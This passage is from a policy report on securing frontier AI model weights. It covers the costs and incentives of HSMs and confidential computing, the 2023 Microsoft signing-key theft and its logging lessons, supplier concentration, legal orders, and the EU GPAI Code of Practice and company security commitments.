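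A developer that rents a private HSM can also show a customer, insurer or regulator the HSM's certificate, settings and logs, which are more convincing than a general promise of good security. But the developer could show the same evidence if the HSM came free with the account, so this is a reason to offer a product that outsiders can check, whether or not the provider charges extra for it.

### Why developers may buy too little

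A developer whose model is stolen loses sales and part of its lead over competitors. Other people may suffer fraud, cyberattacks or worse, and the developer will rarely have to compensate them. Economists call such harm to outsiders an *externality*, and people usually spend too little on preventing it.

Let *c* be the yearly cost of a protection, *r* the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of theft, *L* the developer's own loss from a theft and *H* the harm to everybody else. Buying it pays for the developer if

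*c* < *r* × *L*,

and it pays for society as a whole if

*c* < *r* × (*L* + *H*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $19 billion. The developer runs 100,000 accelerators, which cost about $3.5 billion a year at the $4 an hour assumed earlier.

| Protection | Yearly cost | Cut in yearly theft risk that repays the developer | Cut that repays society |
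|---|---|---|---|
| Private HSMs in two regions | $84,000 | 0.008 percentage points | 0.0004 percentage points |
| Confidential computing, with a 3–5% loss of throughput | $105–175 million | 10.5–17.5 percentage points | 0.5–0.9 percentage points |

HSMs are worth buying even for a developer that considers only its own interests, because they need to prevent only one theft in about 12,000 years to cover their cost. If confidential computing lowered the yearly risk of theft from 3 percent to 1 percent, society would gain far more than the technology cost, but the developer would lose money by using it.

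The result depends heavily on the two assumed losses. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might lose much more than $1 billion, which would make it more willing to pay. The harm to outsiders could be close to zero if the model is no more capable than one anyone can download.

Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Some of these researchers work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security assessments and could profit from the paper's recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The case for public money also follows from the arithmetic above, as long as outsiders would bear a large part of the harm.

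A provider that earns money from a premium version also has a reason to leave useful features out of the basic one, even when they would cost little to include.

A developer that has paid for "confidential" servers may also think the label covers more than it does and consider the problem solved. NVIDIA does not rely on its version to stop side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing, or to stop a model server from writing users' requests to its own logs. The extra charge can make this worse if the purchase uses up the security team's budget or the executives' attention.

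### Engineering time, speed and capacity

At the prices above, two private HSMs cost about as much in a year as renting two or three accelerators. Price is therefore unlikely to be the reason a frontier developer goes without them. Gekker and colleagues name other causes of delay in security fixes, including integration work and an organization's limited capacity to do it.

To protect model weights with an HSM, a developer first has to find every copy. In *Security*, a talk to an AI safety audience, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers' own machines, including laptops, sometimes still held weights. An HSM doesn't protect an unencrypted copy on a laptop. The developer has to remove such copies, change the software that loads models, decide which servers may receive keys, and practice recovering from a lost key. If something goes wrong, a popular service may go down.

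Strict security also slows research. Thiergart argued that the extreme separation of information in US classified programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, and that few top engineers would move to the desert to work beside a remote data center. Thiergart also suggested offering companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a given security level. That would strongly motivate a company short of electricity and data centers, while a discount on HSMs would have little effect.

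If chips and power are scarce, a developer may not be able to replace the throughput lost to confidential computing at any price. Developers also cannot yet buy the most protective options, such as isolated facilities and tamper-proof accelerators, as standard products, whatever their budget.

### The least protected copy

A developer may keep the same model in a training cluster, several cloud regions and some customers' data centers. One successful theft anywhere is enough to lose it. If the sites are independent and site *i* has a yearly theft risk of *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

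*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If ten sites each have an illustrative, independent 0.5 percent risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9 percent. If one site's risk is 5 percent, that chance rises to 9.2 percent.

| Ten sites | Chance of at least one theft in a year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% |
| Nine at 0.5%, one at 5% | 9.2% | 38% |
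| Nine improved to 0.25%, one still at 5% | 7.1% | 31% |
| Nine made perfectly safe, one still at 5% | 5.0% | 23% |

Bringing the weak site up to the standard of the other nine lowers the yearly risk to 4.9 percent, a slightly larger reduction than making those nine perfectly safe. A developer that buys the best protection for its main data center but leaves a customer's installation on the basic grade would therefore probably have reduced the risk more by spending the money on that installation.

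The formula assumes that the thief chooses sites at random. A capable thief looks for the weakest one, so the developer's risk may well be higher than 5 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to ten companies with similarly capable models. If one of them skips protection, a thief can get the dangerous capability there, and the other nine companies' spending protects the public much less. Those nine still benefit because the spending protects their own trade secrets. The main problem with leaving protection optional is that the company least willing to pay for it has a large influence on everybody's risk.

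### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts.

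Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign *tokens*, small files that show a mail server that a user has logged in. Anybody with the key could forge a token for any user. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let forged tokens open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, including business and government mailboxes.

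The key should not have been valid by then, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But its consumer login system still relied on staff to replace keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them after that process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. It had no automatic warning for keys that were too old.

Nobody has established how the intruders got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that a quantum computer or an insider was involved. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably been in a *crash dump*, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. The dump had supposedly moved from the secure signing network to a less protected one, where the intruders could reach it through an engineer's account they had taken over in 2021. Microsoft soon realized that it had found no dump containing the key, but it did not correct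 the announcement until March 2024. It still thought an operational mistake of this kind was the most likely explanation.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft had "insufficiently protected" the signing key, and recommended isolated storage with dedicated HSMs where feasible. If the key was stolen from a crash dump, an HSM would probably have prevented the theft, because a non-extractable key is never in the server's memory. But an intruder who controlled the signing server could still have used the HSM to sign forged tokens.

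Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into hardware and automated their replacement. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) adds that the service that signs consumer tokens now runs in confidential VMs, and that the service for business tokens was moving to them. These changes were part of a wider security program that took the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

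The theft is good evidence that the price of an HSM is not the main obstacle. Microsoft was already renting HSMs to its customers and could have used its own at cost. It lacked a finished system for replacing keys safely, and after the 2021 outage it put reliability first.

### The logs that Microsoft sold as an upgrade

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On June 15, 2023, its security staff noticed odd access to its mail systems, and the next day a custom alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert used a log of every mailbox item opened. Microsoft included that log only in a premium license, which few if any of the other victims had bought.

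The log affected how quickly two government departments learned of their breaches. The State Department apparently caught the intruders about two days after they entered its mailboxes. The Commerce Department did not have the premium license and learned of its breach from Microsoft on June 23, 17 days after the intruders first got in. Microsoft then switched on the better logs for Commerce, but they covered only activity from that day on. British investigators had the same difficulty because the British victims had not bought the logs either.

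The license alone would not have been enough. The State Department had also spent three years learning what unusual mailbox access looked like, and it investigated the alert despite earlier false alarms. The Board heard that few organizations studied this log in detail and that smaller ones would find it hard to.

The State Department's purchase also protected organizations that had paid nothing. The department's warning led Microsoft to the other 21 organizations and to the stolen key. This positive externality is a reason to expect customers to buy too little detection, since the buyer pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.

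The Board wrote that charging extra for detailed security logs "should stop." By then Microsoft had begun to change its policy. In July 2023, its *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised standard customers detailed email logs and more than 30 other types of record at no extra cost. Microsoft also doubled the standard storage period to 180 days.

In early 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service would get the logs, whatever their license. In a notice, Microsoft scheduled the general release of the email log and others to finish in mid-September 2024, about 14 months after the original promise.

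### How far the comparison with weights holds

In both cases a small secret controls something much larger, and the thief does not have to break any encryption. An attack on a provider is so serious because it can exploit weaknesses that customers cannot fix by paying for more protection. Customers could not have protected the 2016 key by buying an upgrade, because the key belonged to Microsoft. An AI developer that buys a private HSM likewise remains exposed to faults in the provider's login system, which controls who may request a key.

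The differences mostly make weights harder to protect. Microsoft cut off the forged tokens by canceling the stolen key on June 24, but a developer cannot cancel a copied model. The Board recommends replacing signing keys frequently, which would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023. Replacing a wrapping key, however, does not protect weights that a thief has already decrypted.

Logs are also less useful for protecting weights than for protecting emails. The intruders could reach the emails only through Microsoft's servers, where the premium log could record each item they opened. A thief who has the encrypted weights and the data key can decrypt the weights on a private computer, where the cloud provider cannot log it.

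HSMs suit AI developers better than they suit Microsoft's login service. The Board accepted that ordinary HSMs may not be practical at very large scale, and a login service has to sign tokens for more than a billion users. In the earlier example, where 100 servers load a model daily, an HSM gets a request only about every 29 seconds.

The argument for giving logs away applies only partly to private HSMs. Microsoft was already recording some of the logged activity for its own use, so sharing more of it cost relatively little, whereas a private HSM is a physical device reserved for one customer. The case is much stronger for including the cheap parts of key protection in every account, such as a shared HSM, complete key-use logs and an alarm when somebody schedules a key for deletion.

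### Many developers with one supplier

The ten-site calculation assumed that the sites fail independently, but one flaw or one corrupt administrator could expose all of them if they all use the same cloud provider or the same make of HSM.

Suppose a shared flaw has a 0.5 percent chance each year of exposing all ten sites, and there are no other risks. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then 0.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for independent sites, but the thief gets the weights from all ten sites at once. With independent sites, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is about 1 in 10²³. The expected number of sites lost is the same in both cases, at one every 20 years.

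Sharing a supplier is therefore not always worse. If ten copies of the same model exist, having one stolen is about as bad as having all ten stolen, so it makes sense to put them all with the safest supplier. But when ten developers with different models share a supplier, a single flaw could let a foreign state steal a whole industry's work, or let an attacker destroy all ten companies' wrapping keys on the same day.

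A single failure can affect many customers because a few companies supply most of the equipment. Infineon's flaws affected many other manufacturers' products, and one stolen Microsoft key worked for nearly every customer of its email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends giving each customer a separate signing key so that one theft cannot expose them all. AI developers can likewise use a separate wrapping key for each model and, if they can manage the extra work, HSMs from different makers.

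A developer can also make a thief break into two providers. It splits the data key *K* into two random-looking halves,

*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂,

where ⊕ combines them bit by bit, and has each provider's HSM wrap one half. Either half alone reveals nothing about *K*. If each provider has an independent 0.5 percent yearly chance of a breach, the chance that both suffer one in the same year is 0.0025 percent. The drawback is that a model server cannot start if either provider is unavailable. The server also has to put the halves together, so an intruder on that server still gets the whole key.

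### Legal orders to a provider

A government can order a provider to hand over a customer's data. If the provider holds the encrypted weights and can also unwrap the data key, it may be technically able to comply. Buying a private HSM may not change this, because the provider still maintains the device and may control the accounts that use it.

Providers sell foreign governments and companies extra protection under the name of *sovereignty*. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys these products for Stanford University. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw access at any time. After a customer withdraws access, an order served on Microsoft alone would produce only encrypted files that Microsoft cannot read.

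The protection is weaker while the model runs, because the plaintext weights are in the provider's building. Confidential computing keeps ordinary administrators out, but a provider acting under a legal order has physical access and plenty of time. An order can also require a provider to stop serving a customer. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to compensate customers whose data they disclose in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the technical controls do not remove the customer's exposure to US law.

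For a US developer, holding the key elsewhere changes little, since the government can send the order to the developer. It matters more to a European company that stores its models with a US provider. The company can avoid the problem by running its own servers or using a local provider, but it may then get less experienced security staff and older chips. It also has to consider the HSM's manufacturer, because the manufacturer signs the firmware and another government might be able to compel it.

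### Official advice and the EU code

Public authorities have begun to press for key protection, although none of the main documents requires a frontier developer to rent an HSM. The clearest advice is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organizations to encrypt stored model weights and keep the keys in an HSM. For archived models, it recommends keeping the keys in a secure vault or HSM, separate from the encrypted files.

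The advice from the NSA and its partners is voluntary and is meant for organizations that run AI systems built by somebody else, especially on their own premises or in a private cloud. A frontier developer could still use it when deciding what to require of customers that want to host the weights themselves. The NSA and its partners also suggest an HSM as one place to store the weights themselves, which is feasible only for very small models.

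The EU's rules have more force. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives a detailed way to comply ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI). A company that signs the code has to name the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders other than states and its own insiders. It also promises to:

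- keep a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a TPM;
- decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off;
- use confidential computing with attestation "as appropriate."

The TPM is a strange choice for a frontier model because it protects the keys of a single machine, and hundreds of servers may need the same data key. A signatory may substitute another measure if it achieves the same purpose and the company justifies it in a report to the EU's AI Office. An HSM should qualify easily, but so might a cheaper arrangement, and the code doesn't specify a FIPS level or prohibit sharing the device with other customers. The words "as appropriate" give signatories even more discretion over confidential computing, the measure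 that developers have the strongest financial reason to avoid.

The register may do more good than the rule about keys, because a company cannot protect a copy it has forgotten. The code also exempts a model from the security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense for a single company, since a thief would gain little, but it also means that one company can release its competitors from these rules by publishing a powerful model.

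Signing the EU's GPAI Code of Practice is voluntary. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and Anthropic signed too. Meta refused, but still has to obey the AI Act. The European Commission offers signatories simpler compliance and focuses enforcement on whether they keep to the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

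### What the leading companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now share a set of security promises under the code. Each also has its own policy that calls for stronger security as models become more dangerous. These policies mostly describe which attackers to stop or which controls to use, and leave the company to choose its key-storage product.

Anthropic applied a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. These controls included two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing traffic.

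The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger security controls for models that reach its "High" capability level, such as those that could give novices real help in creating known biological threats.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's security levels. Its 2025 versions recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. RAND's SL2 does not require an HSM, while SL4 requires more than standard cloud catalogs offer. Google DeepMind presents some of these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's precautions do little for society if others with similar models don't take them. This least-protected-copy problem gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

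All three companies have revised their policies more than once, and each can do so again without anyone's permission. A promise to the AI Office is harder to withdraw quietly, because signatories must describe their security measures in the report they give the office when they put a model on the market, and explain any departure from the listed measures.

### Evidence on adoption and results

There is little hard evidence on how many frontier developers keep their keys in HSMs. Companies have a reasonable motive not to publish this, since a list of defenses helps an attacker plan. The EU reports should contain some of this information, but developers may send them through a secure channel, so the public may not see the details.

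Thiergart estimated more broadly in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal impression and is now more than 18 months old. Thiergart also helps lead the SL5 Task Force, which wants the companies to do more. If the estimate was right, many developers had not reached the level at which RAND's rules call for private key storage.

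There is even less evidence on whether paid protection prevents theft. Too few cases become public to measure an effect, and those that do are a poor sample. Suppose 12 frontier developers each face a 1 percent yearly risk of theft, and better key storage halves that risk. Over ten years, the expected number of thefts would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

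Tests can provide answers sooner. A developer can hire a team to attack its systems, starting with a stolen production login or an administrator's account. The developer can then record whether the team gets a data key and how long the staff take to notice. Repeating the test after a paid upgrade would show what the upgrade improved. The EU code calls for frequent exercises of this kind "as appropriate." If companies reported the results in a common format, the AI Office could compare the grades of protection without waiting for a theft.
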